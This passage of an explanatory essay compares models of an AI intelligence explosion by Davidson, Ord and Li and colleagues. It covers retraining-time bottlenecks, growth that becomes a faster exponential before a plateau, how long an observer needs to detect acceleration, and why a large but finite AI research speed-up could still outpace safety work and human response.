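| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, a much larger effect than 20 percent. All of the simulations still reach infinity because the spreadsheets treat training as continuous. New methods make each further day of training more effective, and the AI can improve before a training run finishes. The spreadsheets therefore don't test what happens if every new model needs a complete training run of some minimum length.

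Forethought's note and the papers by Ord and by Li and colleagues can reach opposite conclusions without mathematical error because they make different assumptions about training time. Davidson lets training times keep falling, Ord expects them to reach a minimum, and Li and colleagues hold the delay fixed. Cutting a run from 100 days to one day would use up nearly 7 doublings of efficiency, and cutting it from 100 days to one second would use up 23. Davidson notes that retraining could slow progress much more if laboratories could not run enough of the training in parallel to finish it sooner. A minimum seems likely because training is a long sequence of calculations, but nobody has shown that it is anywhere near three months.

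Some improvements, such as better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a finished model, need no retraining and can take effect almost immediately. Some fine-tuning may be nearly as quick. Davidson suggests that large gains of this kind could allow a very fast takeoff. Ord's doubt about an AI that only rewrites its own tools applies here too. Such gains could plausibly produce a short burst of rapid progress, but it is much harder to see how they could continue indefinitely if the model itself doesn't change.

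### A faster exponential, then a plateau

If rounds have a minimum length, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. AI progress starts out exponential, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes superexponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, AI approaches some upper limit and progress levels off.

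Suppose each round doubles A, the first takes 6 months, and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last. With no minimum length for a round, A becomes infinite after 60 months. If no round can take less than a month, A grows just as it would without the minimum for the first 50 months, rising 131,000-fold. It then doubles every month, so by month 60 it has risen 134-million-fold instead of becoming infinite.

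In this case, the singular model is accurate for more than four years and over five orders of magnitude, and then fails completely. A model with a singularity cannot reasonably be expected to do better, and it would be very useful until it failed.

Once the rounds stop getting shorter, growth is exponential only if each round multiplies A by about the same factor, which Ord finds plausible. If each round added a fixed amount, growth would become linear. If the gains grew faster than A, growth would be faster than exponential, as in the example with one-year rounds.

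The final plateau might be well below the highest intelligence physically possible. Progress could stop at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. Ord notes that different explosions might therefore end at different levels.

### What measurements can and can't show

No finite stretch of measurements can settle whether a process has a singularity. If A grows at the rate A² until it reaches a million, and at the rate 1,000,000 × A from then on, every measurement up to a million will match a process headed for infinity, but growth afterwards will be only exponential. Slow growth over one range also doesn't prevent an explosion later. Ord therefore treats evidence of increasing returns as limited support for an explosion.

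Chalmers's worry about rescaling a measure of intelligence is less of a problem here. A goes to infinity at a given date if and only if log A does, so using one rather than the other doesn't change whether there is a singularity. The choice of measure still matters, because some measures, such as time horizons, can become infinite while other abilities stay limited.

Even detecting acceleration takes time. Li and colleagues calculated how long an ideal observer would need to distinguish accelerating progress from steady exponential growth, with a 5 percent chance of error either way. The observer sees the exact date of every improvement and knows the starting pace and how much each improvement would speed up the next one. They used the values from Chan and colleagues.

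| Each improvement multiplies A by | Improvements needed | Average months before the observer can decide | Average months left until infinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 1.1 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The observer gets the answer with most of a year left if progress consists of many small steps, but only when the process is almost over if it comes in a few large jumps. Real observers would do worse because they see papers and product releases, not the improvements themselves. Observers also can't use the test to distinguish a singularity from acceleration that later levels off.

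The date would be hard to predict even for someone who knew all the parameters. When each improvement doubles A, the time left is on average 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90 percent range from 2.1 to 7.1 times. These multiples are the same at every stage, so the range narrows in months as the date approaches but stays as wide relative to the time remaining. A government that needed 12 months to prepare and wanted a 95 percent chance of being ready would have to start while the expected doubling time was at least 5.6 months. In Li and colleagues' illustration, it is already below that at the start, at 4.5 months.

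Uncertainty about r can also make the average waiting time infinite, even when an explosion is certain. The wait is extremely long if r is only slightly above 1, and these rare cases dominate the average. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a 90 percent range for r of 0.73 to 2.09, which produces an explosion in 74 percent of cases. Among those, the median wait is about 17 months, but 15 percent take more than five years and 7 percent take more than ten.

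Ord suggests that regulators could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. These reports would not settle whether growth could reach infinity. But a minimum length for a training run is easier to investigate than the shape of an equation at levels nobody has reached, because engineers can study what prevents the run from getting shorter.

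### Danger without a singularity

Ord stresses that none of this makes self-improving AI safe. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, the shape of the growth curve would not change, but each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

Such a speed-up could be dangerous because AI capabilities might advance faster than safety research, and faster than a company or a society could decide how to respond. Each new model would be a bigger jump from the last, leaving less chance to learn from the problems of moderately powerful systems. A lead of a few months would also matter much more than it does now. If the leading company were progressing ten times faster, a rival six months behind would lack progress that used to take five years.
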